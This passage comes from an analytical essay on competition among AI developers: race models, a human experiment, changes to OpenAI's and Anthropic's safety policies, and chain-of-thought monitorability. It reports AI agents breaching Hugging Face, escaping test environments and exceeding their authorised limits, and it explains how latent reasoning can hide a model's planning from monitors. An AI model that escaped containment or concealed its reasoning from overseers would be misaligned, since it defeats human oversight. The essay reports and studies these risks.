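Here *N* is the number of developers and *r* the monthly discount rate. The fraction π is the share of the industry's final value that goes to whoever wins commercial leadership, and κ measures how much an earlier arrival improves the odds of winning. With Gan's numbers the hurdle is about 8.3% a month, 33 times as high as under the common rule. It has these parts:

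- *Discounting, 0.25%.* Later rewards are worth less, just as they are under the common rule.
- *The hazard externality, 0.50%.* An externality is a cost that one party's action imposes on others. A catastrophe at any developer destroys the stakes of all three, but a developer deciding whether to speed up counts only its own loss. Since it ignores two-thirds of the damage to the industry, it wants three times as large a reduction in hazard before it agrees to wait.
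- *The contest for the prize, 7.5%.* A developer that waits alone gives its rivals a better chance of winning. A year's lead over two level rivals would raise a developer's own chance from 33% to 55%. If everyone waits together, nobody's odds change, so this part vanishes under a common rule.

These hurdles produce very different races:

| Who chooses, and how | Share of computing power spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
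|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Three developers, racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three developers, with no prize for speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| A common rule that may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two developers, racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four developers, racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

The last two rows match Armstrong and colleagues' conclusion that more competitors make a race more dangerous. As the number of developers grows, each one ignores a larger share of the damage and has more rivals to take the prize from. In the table, Gan assumes that adding developers doesn't change the industry's total hazard at a given research share. In another version, each new developer adds its own hazard. Developers may then put less into research as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

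### How much weight the 69 months can bear

The calculation starts from the first row of that table. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% chance of catastrophe from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, where they were judgements, and set the research share at 50% by assumption. Gan then chose the value of κ that would make profit-seeking developers race exactly that hard. The 75% is a scenario input, not an estimate of the actual risk. Gan therefore assumes that developers race, and uses the model to calculate how strongly the prize must reward speed for them to race at that pace, and then what the same developers would do under a common rule. The 69 months is a result, but it depends on all of the model's assumptions.

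The result is also extreme, and its direction is much more believable than its size. Spending 0.06% of computing power on capability research is close to stopping it. The developers in the model accept this because they care only about what they own at the end and discount it at just 3% a year. The calculation leaves out the benefits that better AI would bring to customers and the losses a catastrophe would cause outside the industry. Gan therefore presents the common rule as what is best for the developers, which may differ from what is best for society. If the rule may lengthen the takeoff period by no more than a year, the period is 30 months and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 47%.

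Gan repeats the exercise with a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed, which is the forecasting group Samotsvety's estimate of the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100. A common rule reduces the chance to 3.8%. Under that rule, the research share rises to 0.72%, which gives a takeoff period of about 48 months by Gan's formula for arrival dates. Racing developers still move much faster than they would choose together, but the racing hurdle is only about 7 times the common one.

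The lower figure also changes the explanation of why developers race. In the 75% case, removing the reward for speed cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, and making developers count the whole hazard of their own research then cuts it to 6%. Measured in that order, the contest accounts for 91% of the excess risk. If developers count the whole hazard first, the chance drops to 33%, and the contest accounts for only 39% of the excess. The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. A developer that ignores two-thirds of the damage gives three times the relative weight to every reason for speed, including the reward. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65% of the excess in the 75% case and 44% in the 25% case.

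What one would try to fix depends on the size of the danger. If it is extreme, the reward for being first causes most of the excess speed, but if it is moderate, developers would go too fast even without that reward, because they don't bear the others' losses. Below a full-speed risk of about 12%, discounting and the hazard externality alone push developers beyond a 50% research share, leaving nothing for the contest to explain. Gan reports that surveys of AI researchers have produced median risks of 5% to 10%, and argues that the figure for a full-speed takeoff should be higher than these unconditional estimates. That seems right, but nobody knows how much higher it should be.

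Better safety research doesn't solve the problem either. In Gan's model, making it 25% more productive would lower the risk from 75% to 63% if developers kept the same pace. But the racing developers respond by speeding up, raising their research share from 50% to 61%, so the risk falls only to 66%.

Other simplifications are harder to assess. The model assumes that all danger ends when the takeoff period does. The calibration also fails if that period lasts less than about 13 months, because no value of κ then leads developers to choose a 50% share. This is a problem for the assumed share but not for the prediction that developers race, since with κ left at its original value, developers facing a 9-month or 12-month takeoff race as hard as the model allows. The most important restriction is that each developer picks one research share and keeps it throughout, so it cannot slow down when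 a rival does or threaten to speed up if a rival cheats.

### When rivals can hold each other back

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models threats and responses between two firms. Each firm chooses a speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing) and can change it at any moment. A safety threshold, representing what researchers and institutions can handle, rises at a constant speed *g* that is less than 1. There is no danger while the more advanced firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, both firms face a risk of disaster that can grow with that firm's distance from the threshold, and a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

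A firm's profits grow at a rate α with its own capability and shrink at a smaller rate β with its rival's. If both firms race instead of following the threshold, each develops faster by 1 − *g*, so its profits grow faster by (1 − *g*)(α − β). But if the rival races regardless, a firm that holds back gives up profit growth of (1 − *g*)α, because it slows its own development without slowing its rival's. Fudenberg and Koh use these two quantities as cutoffs for the *effective hazard*, the constant hazard rate that would be as costly to the firms as the hazard they actually face when both race forever from the threshold.

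| Effective hazard | What the firms can settle into |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Racing only |
| Between the two | Either racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − *g*)α | Pacing only |

Pacing here means that the leader moves no faster than the threshold while its rival catches up, after which they advance along it together.

In the lowest range, the firms race, and they would also race if they decided together, because each earns more that way despite the danger. Competition therefore doesn't make them go faster than they would choose together. People outside the two firms may still be terribly harmed, since the firms count only their own profits, but an agreement between the firms would not help those people. Competition doesn't speed firms up in the top range either, at least if they start level with the threshold, because the danger there is enough to restrain each of them.

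Rivals can get stuck racing when the effective hazard is in the middle range. Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which α is 2, β is 1, *g* is one half and the discount rate is 3, so the middle range runs from 0.5 to 1. The effective hazard is 0.9. One firm has a small lead and has just reached the safety threshold. Racing on is worth 0.345 to it, in units of its current profits. If it slows down and the rival races anyway, it gives up its lead for a brief period of safety and gets 0.340. If the rival slows down too, the paper's payoff formula gives the leader about 0.370. The leader therefore wants to slow down only if it expects the rival to do the same. Both firms racing and both firms pacing are stable outcomes, and the model does not determine which one they will reach.

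If two equally advanced firms are only a little above the threshold, they pause and wait for safety research to catch up. Beyond a certain distance, they keep racing because they would lose too much growth by waiting, while the danger from their existing models continued. Faster progress in safety, greater danger and more patient firms all make pacing easier to sustain. But when the hazard rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold, racing remains a possible outcome for some levels of danger, even if safety research advances almost as fast as the firms can.

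In the model, greater danger leads to greater safety because the firms know the hazard exactly and fear it when it is high. Real developers have to act on what they believe about the hazard, so one that underestimates it could race in conditions where fear would have led a better-informed firm to choose pacing.

The model also assumes that the threshold rises by itself, regardless of how much safety research developers do, and that everyone can see where it is. Real developers disagree about how safe their models are, so they could end up racing while each believes it is keeping to the threshold. The model also has only two firms, although Fudenberg and Koh think their results might apply to competition between the United States and China.

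### Why hidden progress makes pacing fragile

The analysis so far assumes that firms can see each other's capabilities. In practice, a company may use its best model internally for months before the public hears of it. Fudenberg and Koh represent this delay with a deployment lag *L*, so a new model becomes visible, and starts to earn profits and create risk, only after a time *L* has passed.

If both firms are supposed to be pacing and one secretly races, its rival doesn't notice until the lag, *L*, has passed. By then the cheat is ahead by *L* × (1 − *g*), so a longer lag gives it a larger lead. That lead is permanent because the rival can punish the cheat by racing too, but can't go faster than the maximum speed.

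With the same numbers as before but a constant hazard of 0.9 above the threshold, pacing forever is worth 0.400 to each of two level firms. If the rival responds to cheating with almost no lag, cheating is worth only 0.345. A lag of 0.3 (in abstract time units, not months) raises this to 0.382, still less than pacing. Cheating becomes as profitable as pacing at a lag of about 0.61, and at a lag of 1 it is worth 0.410, so an agreement to pace would collapse. If the danger is small enough that the firms prefer racing anyway, even a very short lag won't make them pace, and if it is very large, they can pace however long the lag. Secrecy determines whether they can pace only at intermediate levels of danger, where racing remains a possible outcome even with a short lag.

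In an earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), the same two economists studied firms that cannot resume development once they have stopped. When the danger is high relative to profits, each firm wants to stop only if its rival does. If the firms can observe each other's decisions only imperfectly, they enter a war of attrition, each holding out in the hope that the other will stop first.

Information makes restraint possible here, but it made the race more dangerous in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where teams learn how strong their rivals are just before making their only decision. A leader that discovers a rival close behind cuts its precautions, and there is no later round in which anyone could reward it for being careful. Fudenberg and Koh's firms instead learn what their rivals have done, and they can respond. A firm that expects its rival to notice a secret acceleration and race in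 return has a reason not to accelerate.

Both effects could operate at once among real developers. Competitors can learn from a published test of an unreleased model whether its maker has kept to an agreed pace and how close the race is. Information about pace is valuable if there is an agreement to protect, but without one, learning how close the race is may simply frighten whoever is ahead. This would favour disclosing a developer's speed over announcing everyone's exact capabilities. Perhaps an evaluator inside the company could report any departure from the agreed pace. However, neither model tests the distinction between speed and capabilities, and a rival might be able to infer one from the other.

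### People playing at being AI companies

All three models assume that developers calculate their best response to one another. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, studied how people behave in a race. Each participant played a company racing one competitor to develop a technology. They recruited participants through Prolific, an online platform for research volunteers. They analysed 2,888 decisions by 338 of them, matched in 172 pairs.

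Each round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, and Unsafe development, which moved them forward 1.5. Two Safe players earned 1 point each in a round, and two Unsafe players earned 2 each. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of ending it. The player who had gone furthest then won 100 points, worth £2, or the two shared the prize if they were level. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The risk was proportional to the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

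Players could be tempted to choose Unsafe even when both would earn far more by staying safe. In a nine-round game, the theoretical average length, two players who always chose Safe would earn 59 points each. Two who always chose Unsafe would each expect about 61 in the group with a maximum risk of 10%, but only 27 in the 60% group and 7 in the 90% group. Yet even in the 90% group, a player who chose Unsafe just once against a rival who always chose Safe would win the whole prize, with only a 10% risk of losing it.

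From the second round on, participants chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10% and 56% of the time in each of the other groups. Fernández Domingos and Han had registered two predictions in advance, and both failed. Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% barely changed how often people chose Unsafe, and people who took larger gambles in a separate task were no more likely to choose it in the race. The 10% group, which the researchers added later, differed from the others by about a third of a standard deviation, a small to moderate effect that was only just statistically significant.

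The clearest other pattern in the data was that people copied their rivals. In the most detailed analysis, a player who had just chosen Safe, and was an average distance from the rival, had about 1.8 times the odds of choosing Unsafe next if the rival had chosen Unsafe. That would raise an even chance to about 65%. A different analysis, which allowed each pair to have its own general tendency towards Unsafe play, found a weaker effect that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057). Some of the apparent copying may therefore come from pairs in which both people were inclined to take risks from the start.

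The evidence is thinner for the paper's title, "Falling behind drives unsafe development", which claims more than the results support. After rounds in which both players had chosen Safe, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.3 times as high for each step they were behind, enough to raise a 50% chance to 57%. This result was barely significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant in an otherwise identical analysis that left out the player's first choice of the game (p = 0.113). The pattern also reversed after rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, with players who were ahead more likely to choose Unsafe again. A simpler analysis that averaged over all situations found no significant effect of position, and its estimate pointed slightly towards more Unsafe play by the leaders. Fernández Domingos and Han describe the analyses as exploratory and warn that the associations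 need not be causal.

The copying is more relevant to companies than the result about falling behind, and it fits Pachocki's worry that developers might abandon readable reasoning merely because they believed a rival had. But the stakes were very different, since the players competed for a bonus of a few pounds and a company's survival could depend on a real race. A board that takes weeks over a decision, with lawyers and regulators watching, may also behave very differently from a volunteer with a two-minute limit. The players risked only their own money, while much of the harm from a real race could fall on others. That would remove one of the players' reasons for caution, though a company might also worry about its reputation or its staff.

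The participants could see their rival's past choices, progress, and accumulated risk. They had the visibility that Fudenberg and Koh's firms need for pacing, but still chose Unsafe more than half the time. However, they couldn't talk or make an agreement, and had few rounds to build trust. The experiment's main limitation is that it had no comparison group developing the same technology alone, so it can't show how much of the participants' risk-taking was due to competition.

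## What competition has done to safeguards at AI companies

Models and experiments can explain why rivals might neglect safety, but evidence of whether they have done so must come from the companies' conduct. That conduct is hard to interpret because frontier developers are always competing, even when they make changes for other reasons. For example, a company may drop a safeguard because it never worked or because a cheaper one does the same job.

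Timing alone does not show that competition weakened a safeguard. Better evidence would be a company giving competition as its reason, a rule that makes the safeguard depend on what rivals do, or accounts of the pressure from people who worked there. Requiring such evidence will exclude some real cases, since few companies would announce that they had skipped a test to beat a rival to market. It can also admit false ones, because a company that finds a safeguard expensive may prefer to blame its competitors.

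### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets the company's rules for capabilities that could lead to severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. It covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI systems that speed up AI research. A model has "High" capability if it makes an existing route to severe harm significantly more dangerous, and OpenAI must then have safeguards before releasing it. A model has "Critical" capability if it opens a new route to severe harm, and OpenAI must then have safeguards during development.

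If OpenAI can rigorously confirm that a rival has released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, one clause lets it "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require". OpenAI must first judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's "in order to avoid a race to the bottom on safety".

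This rule refers to rivals, so it meets the standard. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the post that announced it, put it more bluntly: "we may adjust our requirements." Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause the next day. The clause allows OpenAI to lower its safeguards, but it isn't evidence that OpenAI has done so.

The argument for the clause is reasonable when the danger comes from malicious users, but much weaker when it comes from the model itself. If a rival's model will help anyone design a pathogen, someone whom OpenAI's model refuses can use the rival's instead, so OpenAI's safeguard prevents less harm than it did before. But a rival's carelessness doesn't make OpenAI's own model less likely to break out of OpenAI's computers. The framework describes separate safeguards for malicious users and for misaligned models, but the clause applies to both.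 Its condition about overall risk should prevent OpenAI from weakening its safeguards against misaligned models, provided that OpenAI, which judges whether the condition is met, applies it strictly.

The promise to stay above the rival also protects less than it seems to. Suppose three developers have safeguards worth 10 on some scale, a fourth has safeguards worth 3, and the first three all adopt OpenAI's clause. Each of the three could weaken its safeguards to just above 3 and still keep its promise. Only the condition about overall risk would prevent this, and each developer might honestly judge that its own cut adds little to a danger that already exists.

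OpenAI also takes its rivals into account in ordinary decisions. Under its framework, the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of senior staff, should consider the "baseline risk from other deployments" when it decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. This includes what other companies have released and how well they have protected it. Considering this makes some sense for the same reason as the clause, but it means a rival's release can affect the outcome without any formal change in OpenAI's requirements.

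### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic made a stronger promise than OpenAI and then withdrew it. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 tied each level of capability to a set of safeguards, which the company called an AI Safety Level (ASL). PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, which required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, no longer contains the pledge.

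Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to "a collective action problem" among competing developers, in which each one's sensible choice leads to a result that is bad for all of them. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. The policy now separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

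Anthropic gave up the pledge because it expected its rivals to be careless. It did so before it had to choose between pausing and falling behind, a situation it concedes "has not yet arisen". In Fudenberg and Koh's model, such an expectation can be enough to keep a firm from slowing down, because at intermediate levels of danger a firm slows down only if it believes its rival will too.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, still has an appendix on competitors, which sets out when Anthropic would wait. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will "delay AI development and deployment as needed" until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that *every* competitor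 that has such a model, or soon will, can make that argument, and its own safeguards fall short of theirs. In a close race, then, neither commitment applies if even one of those competitors can't make the argument.

Competition had begun to weaken the text of the old pledge well before 2026. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, says in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that the text had always allowed for rivals who did not make similar commitments. He admits that it was easy to get the impression of a binding promise. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, trace how that allowance grew. In 2023 it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer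 was about to pass one of its thresholds without equivalent measures.

Williams and Freund doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused, and they came to think it was better for a company to be honest than to maintain a promise it wouldn't keep. They also point out that the old rule gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause.

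Their most important observation is that Anthropic's starting point has changed. Under the old policy, it began with strong safeguards and could lower them if its rivals did not match them, whereas under the new one it begins with weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if its rivals do so or if it has a clear lead. This matters even if every company is willing to cooperate. Two companies that follow the old rule will both stay careful, because neither gives the other a reason to change, but two that follow the new rule can each wait indefinitely for the other to begin. Anthropic has softened this a little by promising to make a significant effort to match a competitor's better safeguards when it could adopt them at a similar cost, though it does not promise to delay a model to do so.

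Besides competition, Anthropic (2026) blamed a political climate hostile to regulation and the difficulty of telling whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high either. Some of the strictest safeguards may also be beyond any single company. Anthropic cites a report by the research institute RAND, which judged that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need government help. A developer with no rivals would face the same obstacle, but it could wait for that help.

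No safeguard then in use became weaker. Anthropic kept its ASL-3 protections, which include filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons, and promised to maintain them whatever its rivals do. But it withdrew promises about more capable models. For example, it had planned to protect its model weights against theft by states once its models reached a higher capability level, and this is now only a recommendation to the industry.

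Competition had also helped to spread such policies. Anthropic had hoped for a "race to the top", in which companies would copy one another's safeguards. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's 2023 policy, and Williams and Freund count 11 companies that have followed Anthropic. Williams and Freund worry that other companies could now follow Anthropic again, using version 3.0 as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

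### Where the link to competition is weaker

Shorter testing would be the most direct evidence for the first premise. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* cites reports from the spring of 2025 that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since releasing GPT-4. This account is second-hand, so it carries less weight than the policy texts. A race would shorten reviews, but better tools could too, and the two explanations have very different implications for safety.

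OpenAI says it tests faster because it can now improve models more often, as advances in reasoning don't always need a major new training run. Its 2025 framework relies on automated tests that can keep up with more frequent releases, with slower expert studies as a check on those tests. OpenAI doesn't mention rivals in this explanation, though they may also influence the pace of its releases.

Two changes at Anthropic show why loosening a safety rule does not prove that a company is responding to competition. In October 2024 it lengthened the maximum interval between full evaluations from three months to six. Anthropic said the shorter interval had forced its teams to run frequent tests when they could have been designing better ones. In May 2025 it narrowed its ASL-3 security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders, the same month it first put ASL-3 safeguards into use. The timing is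 awkward, but Anthropic argued that the main biological threat came from large numbers of users getting around a model's safeguards, and that this was much more likely to happen through a trick that works on the public product than through theft by an employee. Even if both arguments are wrong, competition may not have influenced either decision.

*OpenAI расформировала свою команду по экстремальным рискам ИИ* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT that relays a Financial Times report, says that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team, which ran the company's framework, in late July 2026 and divided the work on biological and cyber risks among other teams. The framework remained in force, but OpenAI lost a separate unit responsible for the worst scenarios. The article mentions no competitive motive, and a company might reasonably want safety specialists to sit with the engineers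 whose work they check.

Olson, in *Altman's Opaque AI Is creating a new security dilemma*, connects OpenAI's release of the less monitorable GPT-6 Astra with its hopes of going public at a trillion-dollar valuation. This is plausible, but it is an outsider's inference about OpenAI's motive. She has stronger evidence in Anthropic's June 2026 statement that it was developing AI systems that could improve themselves. The company conceded that people might lose control of these systems, but argued that if it paused, the "least cautious actors" would catch up. This is the same reasoning as in the February policy, applied to work already under way.

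### What 272 experts expected

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts how dangerous they considered competition and 23 other sources of AI risk. The study ran for three rounds in late 2025 and used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. For each risk within their expertise, experts estimated the probability that its severity from 2025 to 2030 would fall at each level from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic).

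Competitive dynamics received an average severity of 3.49, level with dangerous AI capabilities and with AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks at the top of the list. The experts put the chance of a catastrophic outcome from competition at 16.6% (95% confidence interval 12.0% to 21.6%) if companies and governments carried on as before. Examples of a catastrophic outcome were more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. A single bad cyberattack might cause losses that large while killing far fewer than a million people.

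The experts also considered a future in which companies and governments make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks. In that scenario, the figure for competition fell by well over half, to about 7%. The figure for dangerous capabilities fell from 21.5% to 12%, and the figure for weapons and cyberattacks fell from 21% to 12%. Saeri and colleagues warn that larger risks may fall more just because they start higher, but that can't explain why competition, which started lower than the other two, ended up so far below them.

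The scenario assumes that companies and governments make an effort to manage competition, but a race is dangerous because it discourages that effort. The experts may have meant that the problem would be manageable if everyone agreed to manage it, so their view may not show that competition is easier to deal with than most dangers from AI. The description of the efforts was also deliberately brief, so different experts could have had quite different policies in mind.

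Another limitation of the study is that the experts rated how much harm a competitive race could do, but were not asked whether any company had weakened a safeguard because of one. The definition they received describes competition as "increasing the risk they release unsafe and error-prone systems". When all the experts chose their three greatest concerns from the whole list, competitive dynamics was not among the five most popular choices. However, many experts mentioned pressure to be first among their reasons for rating other risks as severe. If they are right, competition does much of its damage by making other dangers worse.

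### The pauses of 2026

The best evidence against the first premise is that OpenAI repeatedly stopped work in 2026 while its rivals were free to continue. The first pauses followed a cyber evaluation in July in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* and Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) give most of the details of the summer pauses, and The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* does the same for the autumn.

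| What OpenAI stopped | What triggered it | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Research runs in which frontier models could execute code or reach the internet | The Hugging Face incident | Resumed one by one, some of them fairly quickly |
| Certain frontier training, including some of Astra's | The Hugging Face incident | Two weeks |
| Internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls | An assessment of Astra's cyber capabilities | Announced 7 August; much of it still on hold on 18 August |
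| Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | The need for a more secure training environment after the incident | Until 28 August |
| Training and internal use of its most capable models | A research model gained limited internet access | 20 September to 1 October |

These pauses were partial. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported on 18 August that smaller training runs and work on customer products were continuing. OpenAI could therefore keep selling its existing models while it repaired the environment where it was building the next ones. But Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, told reporters that teams would have to wait "as long as it takes" to meet the new requirements, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*.

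OpenAI wrote in August that the work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". The delays were probably too short to change its position in the race much. The formula in Gan's model of three racing developers implies that losing 11 days to both rivals would lower a company's chance of winning by about 0.6 percentage points. A company that accepts such a loss might still refuse to stop for six months.

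The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI now requires closer monitoring of its most capable training runs, which uses roughly 20% more computing power. This lasting commitment may be better evidence of restraint than a less demanding measure, which a developer could adopt only to look responsible. But the same article reports that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped. The claim that it skipped monitoring to save computing power would need the same kind of evidence as any other claim about competition.

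A pause doesn't prove that a company has put safety ahead of its position in the race. OpenAI would have had some reason to stop even if it cared only about winning. An AI company whose agents have just broken into another firm has to worry about lawsuits, customers and governments. It also needs secure computers, since a model that can escape from a test environment might damage the company's own research.

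OpenAI itself decided when to end each pause. Before resuming in October, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments, and they found previously unknown flaws that let them reach the internet. OpenAI fixed these flaws and cut off its training environments from the live internet, as it explained three weeks later in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. Redwood Research and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had found further weaknesses in a separate pilot review. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the two organisations it had patched all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but that they had not verified this.

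Other companies also held back. Anthropic halted its external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks after discovering that its models, too, had breached real systems during tests. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) notes that this discovery came after OpenAI disclosed its own incident. Meta delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns. In late September, news emerged that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

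### Restraint before harm and after it

Most of this restraint came after something had gone wrong. OpenAI's two-week pause, its hold on the largest training run and its September pause all came after models had escaped the environments meant to contain them. Anthropic's pauses followed breaches of its own.

The pause in Astra's development is a partial exception. OpenAI paused work because of an assessment of what the model could do, and said Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face breach. Axios suggested this might be the first time a frontier developer had committed to slowing one of its own models because of its cyber capabilities. However, the breach had happened less than a month earlier, and according to Business Today, it had made OpenAI realise its safety assumptions were too weak. Without the breach, the company might have been less alarmed by the same assessment.

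OpenAI also had a rule for this situation in its 2025 framework, which required it to "halt further development" of a model with Critical capability until it had specified suitable safeguards. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reports that the company thought Astra might have reached that level. It paused the Astra work that fell short of its new controls, began to rewrite the framework, and launched the model on 3 September, 27 days after announcing the pause. OpenAI had said in the 2025 text that it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical, so the rewrite alone is not suspicious. But a halt can be very short if it lasts only until the company has specified its own standards.

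The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is a clearer case of restraint before release because internal tests prompted it, although it also came after the summer's incidents. In May 2025, a calmer time, Anthropic put its ASL-3 safeguards into use without being sure that its models had crossed the threshold that required them. It did this alone, without a disaster forcing it to act, and later called the cost reasonable. Companies can evidently still take precautions while competing, at least when the cost is manageable.

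In the documented cases, competition has mainly weakened AI companies' more demanding promises about the future. OpenAI reserved the right to lower its requirements if a rival was careless, and Anthropic gave up its pledge to stop before its models became too capable for its safeguards. Both companies were still willing to pause briefly after an incident revealed a danger. That works for a flaw in a test environment, which engineers can repair in a few weeks, but it is too late if the incident is itself an irreversible harm.

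## How a model's reasoning becomes harder to read

A developer needs advance warning to stop a model from doing something irreversible. In reasoning models, the chain of thought has been one of the best places to look for that warning. In 2026, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all reported new difficulties in monitoring chains of thought.

### Why models write down their reasoning

Models write out their reasoning because they can't solve hard problems without it. A language model produces text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. To produce each token, it passes numbers representing the text so far through a series of layers, each of which works on the previous layer's results. A modern frontier model probably has around 100 layers, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese*. A layer can do a vast number of calculations at once, but a calculation that depends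 on the result of another has to happen in a later layer. One pass through the network can therefore do only a limited number of steps in a row. Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, calls this limit the model's *depth*.

Suppose a puzzle takes 300 steps, each of which needs the answer to the one before, and each layer of a model can do one step. A model with 100 layers gets a third of the way in one pass. If it writes down its intermediate result, that text enters at the bottom of the network on the next pass, and the model can do another 100 steps. It finishes on the third pass, having written down at least two intermediate results. Real networks don't divide their work this neatly, but the number of steps they can do in sequence in one pass is limited. Later passes can look up numbers from earlier ones, but this adds no steps, because a layer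 can use only what lower layers produced. An ordinary model can get a result back to the bottom only by writing it as text.

Developers adopted the chain of thought to make models more capable, and Astral Codex Ten describes its value for safety as a coincidence. That value depends on the model needing to write out its reasoning, because a harmful plan short enough to work out in a single forward pass might never appear in the text.

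### What developers could gain by using less text

Text can carry much less information than a network's intermediate results can. Suppose a model picks each token from a vocabulary of 200,000. Each token then carries at most log₂ 200,000, or about 17.6, bits of information. An intermediate result inside the network might be a vector (a list of numbers) with 10,000 entries. At 16 bits per entry, the vector has room for 160,000 bits, roughly 9,000 times as much as the token.

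This compares capacities, not amounts of reasoning. Many of the vector's entries may be redundant, and a model can write as many tokens as it needs. But each token requires another pass through the network, which adds to the computing bill. Kahn (2026), in *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step*, notes that many businesses were complaining about the cost of frontier models at the time. Mint's *Caution*, an opinion column, describes models that disclose less of their working as potentially more powerful and cheaper to run, which would give their maker a commercial advantage.

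Latent reasoning is the most direct way to avoid the narrow channel of written tokens. The model takes the vector of numbers from the top of the network and feeds it back in at the bottom without turning it into a token. It repeats this several times and writes only the final answer. The vector might begin 0.4, 0.1, 5, 0.443 and continue for thousands of entries, and nobody can tell by looking at it whether the model is doing arithmetic or planning to break into a computer.

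So far, latent reasoning has improved efficiency more than ability. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, tested a small model on school mathematics. It got about 26% of the problems right when it answered immediately, about 56% with latent reasoning and 62% with written reasoning. On common-sense questions, the two latent versions did slightly better than the written one, but a version that answered immediately did best. According to Davies and Bearman, no developer has confirmed using a latent reasoning design in a frontier model.

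Recurrent depth is a milder change. Astral Codex Ten explains it with a network of four layers:

1. The numbers pass through layers 1, 2 and 3.
2. From layer 3 they go back to layer 2, and they pass through layers 2 and 3 twice more.
3. They continue to layer 4, and the model writes a token as usual.

The full route through the layers is 1, 2, 3, 2, 3, 2, 3, 4. With only four layers, the model can take eight steps before it writes anything, twice as many as if it used each layer once.

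| Design | What goes back through the network | What an observer can read |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reasoning model | A token after each pass | The text between passes |
| Recurrent depth | Numbers, for a set number of loops, then a token | The text between passes, with more unwritten work behind each token |
| Latent reasoning | Numbers in place of tokens | The final answer |

An eight-layer network without loops has the same depth as the looped one, and developers have been adding layers for years. Astral Codex Ten therefore argues that looping is no worse for monitoring than adding layers. Looping is also less useful to the model, because a new layer has its own weights, which can store new knowledge, while a loop reuses the same weights, much as a mathematician might spend longer on a problem without learning any new techniques.

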